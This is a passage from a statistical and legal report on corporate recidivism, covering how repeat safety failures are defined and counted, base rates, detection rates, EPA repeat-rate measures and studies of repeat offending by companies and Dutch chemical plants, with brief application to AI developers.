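# Whether organisations with past safety failures repeat them: base rates and predictors of recurrence

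## What counts as a failure, a repeat and a base rate

Recidivism is a past offender's return to offending. Criminologists have long studied it in individuals, and researchers, prosecutors and safety regulators also ask about it in organisations such as airlines, chemical plants, mines and, more recently, companies that develop AI systems. An overseer, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, usually wants to know how much more likely than its peers an organisation is to fail again after failing once, and whether the difference justifies treating it differently.

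The base rate of repeat failure depends on what counts as a failure, what counts as a repeat, and what counts as the same organisation after a merger or a change of management. Redrafting a definition can turn a company with a clean record into a repeat offender, and this has happened more than once in US law.

### Accidents, breaches and broken commitments

A safety failure can be an accident, a breach of a safety rule or a broken safety commitment, and each can occur without the others. Suppose a warehouse company has publicly promised to publish its near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) every quarter. In spring, a stretch of floor that had passed inspection gives way, a forklift tips and the driver breaks an arm. This is an accident, but the company has broken no rule and kept its promise. In summer, an inspector finds a ladder with rungs 13 inches apart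 where the standard allows 12. This is a breach, although nobody has been hurt. In autumn, the company does not publish its near-miss figures. It has broken its commitment, although no law required publication and nobody was injured.

The ladder example comes from the *Field Operations Manual*, the inspectors' handbook of the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA classes the extra inch as de minimis, meaning that it departs from the letter of a standard but has no direct or immediate bearing on safety. The handbook also covers dangers that no specific rule addresses. Forklifts tip over easily, but OSHA's forklift standard does not require drivers to use restraints. Inspectors can still cite an employer whose drivers leave their fitted seat belts undone, because employers have a general duty to deal with serious recognised hazards. Dangerous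 practices and unlawful ones are therefore harder to separate than the warehouse example suggests.

The three kinds of failure are discovered in different ways. A serious accident is hard to hide, but an inspector usually has to find a breach, and someone has to remember a commitment and check whether it was kept. Evidence is needed to show that a record of one kind predicts failures of another. This report calls a safety failure of any kind by an AI developer a "lapse", whether or not it caused harm or broke a law.

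### Base rates, repeat rates and relative risk

A base rate is how often an event happens in a reference group over a stated period, ignoring the details of any particular case. A repeat rate is the share of a defined group of past offenders found to fail again within a stated period. Relative risk is the failure rate of past offenders divided by the rate of a stated comparison group. Absolute risk is the chance that a given organisation fails in the period.

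These measures can differ widely. Suppose a regulator follows 1,000 chemical plants for five years, and 50 of them had a serious accident in the five years before that.

| Record at the start | Plants | Plants with an accident in the next five years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier accident | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| No earlier accident | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| All plants | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

Over the five years, the base rate is 2.4%, the repeat rate is 10%, and the rate at plants with clean records is 2%. The relative risk is 10 divided by 2, so the 50 plants with past failures are five times as likely to have an accident as plants with clean records. Still, 45 of the 50 get through the five years without one, and each has only about a 2% chance of an accident in any single year. Plants with clean records have 19 of the 24 accidents, so an overseer who watched only the 50 plants with past failures,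 and prevented every accident there, would still see about four fifths of the accidents happen.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If 15% of clean plants had accidents, the same relative risk of five would mean that 75% of marked plants did, so a repeat would be likely. A relative risk is therefore nearly useless without the base rate it multiplies. It also depends on the comparison group. Comparing the marked plants with all 1,000 plants, including the marked ones, lowers it from five to about 4.2. Even when the absolute risk is low, the response should depend on how severe the failure would be, since a 10% chance of an explosion calls for more action than a 10% chance of a badly spaced ladder.

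Real figures also require exposure and the detection rate, which the table leaves out. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, and the detection rate is the share of failures that the record-keeper learns about. Prosecutors make a rough allowance for exposure. Under the US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, they ask whether a company in a highly regulated industry has a regulatory history comparable to that of similar companies, since a long list of violations means less if every competitor has one.

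### When a second failure is a repeat

Suppose an oil refiner has a fire at its northern site because managers skipped maintenance on a pump. Three years later, a worker at the same site falls from scaffolding that a contractor put up badly. A year after that, skipped maintenance leads to a toxic gas release at the southern site. An overseer who counts only further fires finds no repeats. Counting failures at the same site gives one repeat, the fall, and counting failures with the same cause gives a different one, the gas release. Counting every later failure gives two.

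OSHA counts repeats by hazard. An employer commits a repeated violation if OSHA has already cited it for the same or a "substantially similar" condition. Breaking the same standard twice is not always enough. In the handbook's example, an employer first fails to require safety footwear and later fails to require hard hats. Both failures breach one standard on protective equipment, but OSHA does not treat the second as a repeat because the hazards differ. OSHA can also treat breaches of different standards as a repeat if the hazards are alike. The workplace and the supervisor need not be the same, but the employer must have corrected the first violation. If the hazard was there all along, OSHA calls it a failure to abate. This distinction is worth keeping in any count, because one uncorrected fault that two inspectors find would otherwise look like a repeat.

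Even this fairly careful definition has been contested. A US appeals court, in an opinion published on Justia, set out three readings of "repeated" from earlier cases. One requires only two substantially similar violations. Under another, an employer that breaks the same specific standard twice is presumed to have repeated a violation, but can rebut this by showing that the two violations were different. The court thought the difference between these two readings was the burden of proof. The third reading is narrower than both.

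The number of repeats also depends on how far back the regulator looks. OSHA's general policy is to look back five years, but OSHA (1999) treated such limits on time and place as enforcement policy, not as part of the definition of a repeated violation. According to the National Safety Council's *OSHA and Repeat Violations*, the agency at first required a breach of exactly the same standard, later widened this to substantially similar violations, and early in the Obama administration lengthened the window from three years to five. The count of OSHA's repeat citations could therefore rise across those changes even if employers' behaviour did not change.

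The Justice Department made a similar change in March 2026 to its policy on when a company that reports its own crime can avoid prosecution, which counts recidivism against the company. Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* compares the old and new wording. The old test, which applied in the department's Criminal Division, required a criminal case that was both within the last five years and based on similar misconduct. Under the new test, which also appears in Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), either condition is enough. Unlike the old test, the new one counts a company as a recidivist if it has a twelve-year-old fraud case and a new fraud, or a three-year-old pollution case and a new bribery case.

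Whether an offence counts as a repeat also depends on the type of legal outcome. *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), which the U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes to help federal judges sentence companies, defines similar misconduct broadly. A company that once defrauded Medicare, the public health insurer, and now commits some other fraud has repeated itself, whichever statutes it broke. But only convictions and pleas of guilty or no contest count as a prior criminal record. This excludes deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend charges and later drop them if the company meets set conditions. The law professor Kaleb Byars objects that the guidelines do count such agreements against individuals, and that prosecutors regularly settle corporate cases this way (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*).

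The best definition of a repeat depends on its use. For predicting the next failure, matching on the cause of the last one is probably the most informative, and the Justice Department asks whether two episodes had the same root cause or involved the same people. But finding the cause takes a good enough investigation, and most records give only the type of event, the place and the date. Counting any further failure as a repeat requires the least judgement, though it makes large organisations look like habitual offenders simply because they do more.

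### Who the repeater is

Companies merge, sell divisions, rename themselves and replace their staff. Under the Sentencing Commission's rule, a record stays with the business regardless of its legal form or ownership. If two companies merge and carry on as separately managed divisions, each division keeps its own history. If a company reorganises as a new legal entity, the new entity inherits the old record. A buyer that acquires only another company's physical assets, without the ongoing business, does not inherit that company's record. If a subsidiary or division has its own management, a high degree of autonomy and its own books, only its own past counts against it.

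Counting offences by corporate group instead of by subsidiary can greatly increase the number of repeats. One Australian study treated 33 parent companies and their 1,908 subsidiaries as 33 corporate groups. Each group had nearly 60 subsidiaries on average, which gave it many chances to commit a second offence. If each subsidiary were treated as a separate offender, many of those repeats would be counted as unconnected first offences.

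Prosecutors have more latitude than judges. The Justice Department does not treat corporate structure as decisive, and gives an affiliate's record more weight if the two entities share management or compliance resources. It gives minimal weight to an acquired company's misconduct before the purchase, provided the buyer has brought the company into a sound compliance programme and dealt with the root causes. It gives the most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct under the same personnel or management.

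In *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (2019), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis starts from the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its owner has replaced every plank. He argues that a corporate offender persists for as long as the trait that caused the offence, whether that trait is a culture of impossible sales targets or a gap in the compliance programme. A court would identify the trait and then ask which present-day company, if any, still has it. Diamantis doubts that personnel are the right thing to follow, drawing on organisational research in which newcomers adapt to a company's procedures and culture, so that gradual staff turnover seldom changes how it behaves. Wholesale replacement might, mainly because it makes room for other changes. New shareholders matter even less, since few of them help run the business. Diamantis concedes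 that nobody knows for sure which traits cause corporate crime.

*Successor Identity* explains that current US law holds successor companies liable for all their predecessors' crimes. It argues that they should be liable only when they inherit the predecessor's compliance failings.

Diamantis's proposal has considerable merit as a theory of who deserves punishment, but it would distort a count of repeats. If a company that cures the fault becomes a different company, every successful reformer drops out of the group of past offenders, and the definition itself inflates the repeat rate among those left. An overseer wants to know how often past offenders cure the fault. The Sentencing Commission's approach suits that purpose better because it identifies the organisation without considering whether it has improved. Researchers can then test whether new managers, staff turnover and repaired procedures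 predict recurrence.

Tracking organisations can miss repeat failures. *Corporate criminal careers*, a 2021 article, raises the question of whether research should focus on individuals or organisations. If the danger lies in a particular executive, it may leave with that person and turn up on another company's record as a first offence.

### Four measures from research on criminal careers

A repeat rate records only whether an organisation failed again. Criminologists use a fuller description, which developed from the work of a US National Academy of Sciences panel in the 1980s and treats any sequence of offences, however short, as a criminal career. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of corporate offending over time and adapts the panel's four measures to companies.

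Participation is the share of a population that offends at least once during the observation period. It is higher when the period is longer and when more minor offences are included. It also depends on the stage at which a case is counted. For companies, Kluin and colleagues compare the opening of a case to an arrest and its conclusion to a conviction.

Frequency, which criminologists write as the Greek letter lambda, is the number of offences per active offender in a given time. Multiplying participation by frequency gives the failure rate of the whole group, but very different groups can have the same rate. An industry with 20 failures a year per 100 companies may have 20 companies that fail once each, or two that fail ten times each. In the second case, knowing which companies failed last year could be very useful if the same two keep failing.

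Crime mix covers the types of offence, how serious they are and whether they get worse, and it can help identify their causes. A company that keeps breaking one set of rules may lack the expertise needed to follow them, and Kluin and colleagues suggest an equally specific response. Breaches of unrelated rules are more likely to come from the company's culture or structure.

Duration is the time from first offence to last, and for companies it is probably the hardest of the four to measure. A price-fixing conspiracy can run for years before anyone discovers it, and members may join and leave during that time. Most studies record violations by calendar year, so violations in December and January can look like two years of offending. Companies also drop out of the data when they close or merge, and a researcher who loses track of one cannot tell whether it stopped offending or continued under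 another name.

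## How repeat rates are calculated and why they differ

Any repeat rate depends on three choices: who is in the group, how long the record-keeper tracks them, and what counts as a repeat. From 1999 to 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported how many polluting facilities returned to serious violations after correcting them. It then dropped the figure from its annual reporting, and the White House budget office later asked it to reconsider. EPA's *Reevaluation of the Use of Recidivism Rate Measures* (2008) works through the three choices in explaining why the agency decided not to revive the measure.

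### The EPA's two-year measure

The agency calculated separate rates under three laws, on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. Under each law, a facility is in significant noncompliance if its violations are serious enough to be a priority for enforcement. For the 2005 rates, the agency started with every facility that had left this status during fiscal year 2003. It followed each one for 24 months and counted a repeat if the facility returned to significant noncompliance under the same law. For air and waste, it then removed facilities that had no recorded repeat and no inspection in those two years, because their compliance was unknown. The repeat rate was the share of the remaining facilities that had a repeat.

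The results were 26% for air, 44% for water and 12% for hazardous waste, but EPA warned against comparing the three. Water had the highest rate in every year from 1999 to 2005 and waste the lowest, probably because the water law makes large dischargers report their own pollution, while regulators find most waste violations only through inspections. For the same reason, an AI developer that discloses its lapses could look worse than one that keeps them secret.

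Excluding uninspected facilities also raises the repeat rate substantially. If 12 of 200 facilities are known to have relapsed and inspectors never visited 100 of the others, the rate is 6% with those 100 included and 12% without them. The 12% figure would be a fair estimate for all 200 if inspectors chose facilities at random and missed no relapses. In practice, they choose facilities where they expect problems, which raises the rate, and they miss relapses that begin after their visit, which lowers it.

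The agency's group included facilities that left significant noncompliance for any reason, even if no regulator had taken action against them. Restricting the group to facilities that had faced enforcement would better test whether enforcement works, but the group would then change whenever the agency changed its targets. The agency also followed facilities rather than companies, partly because its databases did not track ownership reliably. A 2005 draft paper by Andrew Miller, which EPA summarises, followed companies and counted enforcement under any environmental law as a repeat. Miller's two-year repeat rates for 1970 to 1997 were 19% after administrative cases and 22% after court cases. The agency's rates also cover two years but otherwise have little in common with Miller's.

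A longer observation period is a better test of lasting reform, but it gives every facility more chances to fail and delays the result. Under a two-year limit, a facility that relapses in month 30 counts as a success. Choosing the starting date can be just as difficult. Researchers who study prisoners have to decide whether to start counting on release from prison or after a closely supervised stay in a halfway house. Similarly, a polluter may spend years on a court-approved clean-up schedule while still technically in breach, and EPA suggested counting from the first full month that the polluter keeps to the schedule. Facilities that never return to compliance have no starting date, so they are left out of the repeat rate, although they may be the worst of all. EPA tracked them on a separate watch list.

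What counts as a repeat also depends on how much proof the record-keeper requires. Waiting for a case to conclude, instead of accepting an inspector's finding, screens out mistaken findings but lowers the rate. It also requires a longer observation period, because cases can take years.

Repeat rates can be hard to compare when each record-keeper decides whom to include and who counts as a repeater. The EPA let the 77 state, territorial and tribal governments it funded to enforce pesticide law make these decisions for themselves. In 2006, the 61 that had taken any enforcement action reported repeat rates from 0 to 44%, which the agency found largely incomparable.

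### Counting firms and counting cases

Two US figures on corporate crime seem to disagree. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* that between 10 and 20% of large corporate criminal resolutions (cases ended by conviction, plea or settlement) had involved repeat offenders. But *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) reports that only 13 of the 240 companies that US authorities had pursued for bribing foreign officials, or about 5.4%, were repeat offenders.

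Much of the gap can come from differences in what each figure counts. For example, if 80 firms have one case each and five have four each, the 85 firms have 100 cases in total.

| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms have more than one case? | 5 of 85 firms | 5.9% |
| How many cases belong to those firms? | 20 of 100 cases | 20% |
| How many cases came after an earlier one at the same firm? | 15 of 100 cases | 15% |

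Monaco's figure is a share of cases, while the bribery figure is a share of companies. Each of the 13 bribery repeaters had two cases, so the 240 companies account for 253 cases. *Grab-Bag of FCPA Enforcement* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) gave a similar total, 256, about a month later. The repeaters' 26 cases are 10.3% of the 253, which is at the bottom of Monaco's range.

The two figures can be reconciled this way only if Monaco's includes repeat offenders' first cases. If prosecutors counted only cases in which the company already had a record, the comparable bribery figure is 13 out of 253, or 5.1%, and the gap remains, though differences in scope could explain it. Monaco was describing large resolutions for all kinds of corporate crime, which probably involve larger companies with more opportunities to offend. A bank with an old price-fixing conviction and a new bribery case might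 count as a repeat offender in her figure but would not be among the 13.

Neither figure is a proper repeat rate, because neither has a fixed observation period. The 240 companies include some that had been at risk of a second case for many years and others that had only just settled their first. The 5.4% would probably rise if researchers followed every company for ten years after its first settlement.

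Counting cases instead of offenders also led people to overestimate how many prisoners return. Studies had suggested that half of the people leaving US state prisons return within three to five years. Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2014), in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison*, used records from 17 states over 13 years and found that about two in three never return. Earlier studies had sampled releases, so someone who went to prison four times had four chances to enter the sample. Rhodes (2014), in *American prisons are not a revolving door*, compares this to interviewing shoppers at a mall, where frequent visitors are more likely to be interviewed. When the data were weighted to represent people instead of releases, 68% never returned in twelve years, 20% returned once and 11% returned more than once. Most of the single returns appeared to be for breaking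 the terms of supervision, not for new crimes.

Both ways of counting are correct, but they suit different purposes. A prison service planning next year's beds needs to know how many releases will lead to a return, while a judge wondering whether most offenders come back needs the share of people who return. An overseer dealing with a company after its first failure should look at what happened to other companies after their first failure. In the example with 85 firms, 5.9% of firms had a second case after their first, but every firm with a second case also had a third. The 15% figure for all cases averages these very different situations, so it is not accurate for any of them.

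### Failures that nobody finds

All these figures leave out undetected failures. Their share is usually unknown, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way to estimate it for corporate fraud. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when an accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists were also scrutinising these companies, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

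Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. The normal detection rate is then a simple ratio:

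detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The combined estimate of the detection rate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45) for the two kinds of misconduct that new auditors were best placed to find. This means that about one fraud in three is detected in normal times. Two other measures of misconduct gave higher detection rates, 0.47 and 0.52.

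Scrutiny probably did not expose every fraud at Andersen's clients, but any that stayed hidden would make the true detection rate even lower than a third. It would be a bigger problem if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for 1998 to 2000. The two groups also had similar detection rates in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. The estimate therefore seems fairly solid for financial fraud at large US companies, although most of the cases are allegations that companies settled. It may not hold for chemical leaks or unsafe software.

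A low detection rate distorts repeat rates in more than one way. In a hypothetical industry of 3,900 companies, 900 had a safety failure in the past five years. Over the next five years, 30% of those 900 fail again, and 10% of the other 3,000 fail for the first time. The regulator finds one failure in three, so it knows about only 300 of the 900 companies that had failed before. Of these 300, 90 fail again and the regulator finds 30. It therefore records a repeat rate of 10% (30 of 300). Dividing this by the detection rate of one third gives the true rate of 30%.

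Relative risk is harder to correct. The 600 offenders whose first failure went undetected are counted among the companies with clean records, bringing that group to 3,600. Of these, 480 fail and the regulator detects 160, giving a recorded failure rate of 4.4%. Past offenders therefore appear 2.25 times as likely to fail as the rest, when the true figure is three times. If the regulator watches known offenders more closely and detects two thirds of their repeat failures, their recorded repeat rate doubles to 20% and the apparent relative risk rises to 4.5, even though no company has changed its behaviour. Because regulators often watch past offenders more closely, a high relative risk in official records may partly reflect the extra scrutiny.

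The example also assumes that no company fails more than once in each period. If a company fails three times, the regulator has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the failures, so dividing by a third would overstate the number of such companies.

Any correction depends heavily on the detection rate chosen. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, studied accounting cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which covered only 0.5% of the company-years in their data. They assumed that misconduct had, on average, a 30% chance of detection, and estimated that no more than 15% of companies were engaged in it. They acknowledged that this estimate depended largely on the assumed detection rate. Assumptions about which companies attract scrutiny also mattered. Companies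 with a lot of cash seemed less likely to cheat, but the pattern could reverse if cash made misconduct harder to detect.

Detection also changes over time. Drew, Segall and Sawyer (2026) describe a presidential order that halted new US foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days. Enforcement was still slow in the second quarter of 2026, according to *FCPA Summer Review 2026*, a bulletin from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Updating the count of 13 repeaters now would probably add few from this period, regardless of how companies behaved. Conversely, as EPA pointed out, a regulator that spends more on enforcement may deter some repeats and still record a higher repeat rate, because it catches more of those that remain.

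Random inspection avoids part of the problem. Each year, the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division fully inspected 68 randomly chosen firms that had faced enforcement in the previous five years. It found violations at 28% in 2005 and 24% in 2006. With only 68 firms, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and EPA calculated that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one between the two years 56% of the time. Even a full inspection may miss violations that ended before the inspectors arrived.

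### When counts and rates disagree

Large organisations have more chances to fail, and regulators may also look at them more often. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007), a study of US companies' compliance with water pollution permits, found that inspectors visited companies more often if they had more facilities. Ranking companies by number of violations can therefore put the wrong one at the top. If one company has eight violations at 40 plants and another has two at four plants, the larger company has four times as many violations but fewer per plant (0.2 against 0.5).

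Company-level repeat rates rise with the number of plants a company has, even if every plant is equally safe. If each plant independently has a 5% chance of a violation in the next two years, a company with four plants has about a 19% chance of at least one, and a company with 40 plants has about an 87% chance. After a first violation, the larger company is therefore much more likely to be counted as a repeater.

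Dividing by exposure corrects for this, but the measure of exposure matters. The number of plants is a poor measure if one company's plants are ten times the size of another's. Dividing violations by inspections would allow for differences in scrutiny, but Simpson and colleagues also found that inspectors visited the companies with the worst records more often. If many of those extra visits find nothing, a bad company's violations per inspection will look better than they should. An overseer should probably calculate violations both per plant and per inspection, and be wary of any ranking that changes between the two. Rates for small companies are also less reliable, since two violations at four plants could easily be bad luck.

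### Why the EPA did not revive its measure

The agency was concerned that the repeat rate would change for reasons unrelated to its own work. State agencies carried out most inspections and enforcement, economic conditions affected compliance, and the mix of facilities in a group changed from year to year. The agency was less concerned about chance variation, because each of its three groups had roughly 250 to 750 facilities.

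EPA illustrated the last problem with invented numbers. An agency takes action against equal numbers of accidental and recalcitrant violators. The repeat rate is 10% among the accidental violators and 90% among the recalcitrant ones, so the overall rate is 50%. The agency then shifts its efforts so that 80% of its targets are recalcitrant. The new strategy lowers repeat rates to 5% among accidental violators and 70% among recalcitrant ones, but the overall rate rises to 57% because the group now contains many more recalcitrant violators. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing repeat rates within each type avoids the problem, but that requires knowing which type each violator is.

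The agency also feared what would happen if managers had to lower the rate. Managers could concentrate on past offenders, but some of these repeat because compliance is extremely expensive for them, and the same effort might prevent more pollution elsewhere. Managers could also manipulate the rate by inspecting facilities they expected to pass or by filling the group with violators whose problems were easy to fix.

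These are strong objections to judging a national enforcement programme by one repeat rate, but weaker objections to using a facility's own history. EPA continued to consider past violations when choosing which facilities to inspect and how large a penalty to seek. It also suggested that analysing how long facilities take to relapse might be more informative than a single percentage, since a two-year rate counts a relapse after one month the same as one after 23 months.

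## How often companies break the law again

Researchers have counted companies' repeat offences since the 1940s. The share of companies they found reoffending ranges from nearly all to none, largely because they used different records and definitions.

### The early counts

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland published the first large count in 1949. He collected the decisions that courts and administrative commissions had made against the 70 largest US manufacturing, mining and trading companies over their lifetimes, which averaged about 45 years. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) gives his total as 980 sanctions, an average of 14 per company. All but two of the companies had more than one.

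Sutherland's method made a high figure likely. He chose companies from lists drawn up in 1929 and 1938 and then looked back over their histories, so most had already had decades in which to offend, and all had grown very large. Fourteen sanctions in 45 years is about one every three years. His count is a poor guide to companies that stayed small or closed early. Later researchers had a similar difficulty. The criminologist Sally Simpson studied violations of US competition law over 55 years, but only 52 companies remained in her final sample, with 477 violations between them, or about nine each.

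Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager's 1980 study covered many more companies over a much shorter time. It recorded 1,415 violations by 582 US corporations in 14 industries, an average of 2.4 each in less than five years. Other researchers later used these data to examine whether offenders specialise. They calculated a diversity index, which is higher when violations are spread more evenly over different types of law. Most industries had many kinds of violation. The index was lowest in oil refining and metal manufacturing (both 0.42) and highest in clothing (0.94) and metal products (0.95). However, an industry can score highly even if each company breaks only one type of law, as long as different companies break different ones.

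### What the long-run studies have in common

Kluin and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and required at least five years of data, so they left out Clinard and Yeager's study. In 27 of the 33, researchers followed the same companies throughout. Most of the companies were large, listed and American, and nearly all the studies relied on official records.

Studies most consistently find that a small number of companies commit a large share of the recorded offences. Repeat offending is also common, and in several studies a company's earlier violations predicted later ones. A study of workplace safety violations at 55 US paper, oil and steel companies found that those with more past violations than their peers also tended to have more later, but that the companies' violations fell in subsequent years. Both results can be true. If one company cuts its violations from 20 to 12 while a rival goes from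 five to three, both have improved, but the company with the worse record still has more violations.

The review found only limited evidence on whether companies tend to repeat the same kind of offence, because most researchers studied one kind or combined all kinds. The studies also disagree about whether sanctions reduce reoffending.

Few of these results are strictly repeat rates, since most researchers reported how many companies ever offended or how offences were distributed among them. One of the closest comes from a 1991 study by Melissa Baucus and Janet Near. According to Kluin and colleagues' summary, 26 (30%) of the 88 large US companies convicted between 1963 and 1981 had more than one conviction. This figure is only a rough guide because it has no fixed observation period. The 2026 review describes the study differently, as covering 182 companies from 1974 to 1983.

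### Inspection findings and legal cases

Two recent studies found very different rates of corporate offending. Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2025) followed 3,385 large US companies and found that authorities had opened legal cases against 15.4% of them for accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive conduct or environmental offences. Kluin and colleagues followed 567 Dutch chemical plants that store or handle enough dangerous material to fall under the Seveso Directive, the European Union's law on preventing major industrial accidents. Inspectors found at least one violation at 93.8% of the plants.

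The table compares these results with Sutherland's and those of three other studies: Alalehto (2010) on large Swedish companies, *Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* (Meester, Kluin and colleagues, 2025) and *Corporate offending in Australia* (Bartlett, Ransley and Forrester, 2020). The Swedish, shipping and US figures are those reported by Kluin and colleagues.

| Study | Companies | Period | Record | Share with a violation |
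|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | 70 largest US non-financial companies | About 45 years each | Court and commission decisions | At least 97% |
| Alalehto | 70 large Swedish companies | 1999–2008 | Court decisions | Over 85% |
| Simpson, Layana and Galvin | 3,385 large US companies | 1996–2013 | Legal cases opened | 15.4% |
| Kluin and colleagues | 567 Dutch chemical plants | 2007–2021 | Inspection findings | 93.8% |
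| Meester and colleagues | 4,036 Dutch shipping companies | 2015–2020 | Inspection findings | 66.2% |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 33 Australian corporate groups | 2010–2015 | Completed regulatory action | 27% |

The difference between the Dutch chemical plants and the US companies probably reflects differences in their records more than in their conduct. Dutch inspectors visit each plant every one to three years, or more often, and check it against a list of requirements. The plants averaged 10.5 inspections each. A plant with a one-in-four chance of a violation at each visit would have a 94% chance of at least one over ten visits. Inspectors actually found something wrong at 56% of visits.

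US authorities do not check all 3,385 companies in this way. A company enters the record only if someone brings a suspected offence to an agency's attention and the agency decides to act, which usually takes something more serious than an ordinary inspection finding. The Dutch register had no measure of severity until recently, so, as Kluin and colleagues point out, an employee drinking coffee in a room where others work with dangerous substances counted the same as gross neglect that leads to a devastating fire.

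Sutherland's longer study period explains only part of why his figure is much higher than that of Simpson, Layana and Galvin. If 15.4% of companies offend in 18 years, and the risk stays constant and is equal for all of them, about 34% would offend in 45 years. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as Sutherland's choice of the very largest companies and the wider range of offences he counted. The type of record does not explain the gap, since both studies used formal legal action.

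An overseer therefore needs a base rate from records of the kind of event it wants to predict. The Dutch figure would greatly overstate the chance of a prosecution, and the US figure would greatly understate the chance that a thorough inspection finds a fault.

### Which companies improve and which get worse

Both teams also studied how offending changed over time, using a statistical model that sorts companies into trajectory groups with similar patterns of yearly violations. Simpson, Layana and Galvin found three groups. Nearly 85% of the US companies never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally throughout, and 2.9%, or about 98 companies, offended often at first and then much less. The two smaller groups add up to 15.4%, the same as the share of companies with any recorded case, so the largest group seems to consist almost entirely of companies with clean records.

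The best-fitting model for the Dutch plants had seven groups. The researchers divided each plant's yearly violations by its number of inspections, so that extra visits alone would not make a plant look worse.

| Violations per inspection, 2007–2021 | Share of plants | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout, below 2 | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Low and falling, below 2 | 16.8% | 6.8% |
| Steady at about 1.7 | 24.3% | 24.0% |
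| Falling, with an average of 1.9 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Falling from about 5 to 2 | 15.3% | 25.4% |
| Falling from about 9 to 3 | 5.8% | 12.7% |
| Rising from about 1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 10.2% |

The 36 plants in the rising group had nearly the best record in 2007 but the worst in 2021. Ranking plants by their total violations over the 15 years could easily miss them. Of the plants with the highest totals, about 40 or more violations each, more than three quarters were improving and only 13% were clearly getting worse. Total violations show which plants have been a problem, but recent violations are a better guide to which ones are a problem now.

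Some of the improvement may be due to inspectors checking less. Across all plants, violations per inspection fell from 2.88 in 2008 to 1.71 in 2021, but violations per topic inspected fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. Kluin and colleagues infer that inspectors covered fewer topics on each visit. Their trajectory groups do not adjust for this, so a plant could appear to improve without committing fewer violations. Narrower inspections would not explain why violations increased in the rising group.

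The researchers could not say why some plants improved and others deteriorated. Most of the groups included plants from different industries, and the register held no information on the plants' size, finances or management.

### How concentrated violations are

Among the Dutch chemical plants, 11% had more than 40 violations each and together accounted for a third of the total. Violations were even more concentrated in Dutch inland shipping, where 9.6% of companies had 49% of them. Among English companies that polluted, 18% committed half of the offences.

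Chance alone can concentrate violations in a minority of companies, so figures like these do not prove that some companies are worse than others. Suppose 100 companies all have the same risk and average one violation each. About 26 of them would have two or more, and those 26 would account for about 63% of all violations.

The differences between the Dutch plants are much too large for this kind of luck to explain. If every plant had had the same risk, with an average of 19.5 violations, nearly all would have had between 10 and 30. About a quarter had five or fewer, and 11% had more than 40. Part of the variation comes from inspections, since some plants had one visit and others had as many as 47. Violations also come in clumps, with up to 37 found at a single visit.

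But the worst plants also had more violations per inspection. The paper's text gives their share of inspections as 19.5%, but a chart gives 12.0%. The chart's figures for inspections are almost identical to its figures for plants, which suggests a mistake in the chart. If the text is right, the worst plants had about twice as many violations per inspection as the rest, so being inspected more often does not explain their record.

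The shipping study by Meester and colleagues grouped companies and individual ships by how their violations changed over time, and found four groups at each level. Among companies, one group had few violations throughout, one had many throughout, one had a rising number and one had a falling number. Among ships, no group had many violations throughout. This could mean that bad practice persists in a company while the problems move from ship to ship. Fleet size could also explain it, since companies with more ships have more chances of a violation each year. Meester and colleagues concluded that the worst offenders keep changing and that regulators need to reidentify them regularly.

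The Australian results show that the concentration of offending depends on how offences are counted. Bartlett and colleagues examined the three largest listed companies in each of 11 industries, together with their subsidiaries, over a six-year period that they describe as five years. Nine of the 33 groups had offended, with 161 offences between them, and three groups accounted for 76% of these. One financial group had 52 offences related to stock trading alone. When the researchers combined offences that regulators had penalised together, the total fell to 38 episodes and the top three groups' share fell to 58%.

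By the same count of episodes, seven of the nine offending groups (78%) had more than one. This is weak evidence that Australian companies break the law again after a regulator has dealt with them, because there were so few groups, they had dozens of subsidiaries on average, and some of the episodes may have overlapped.

### The dispute over price-fixing cartels

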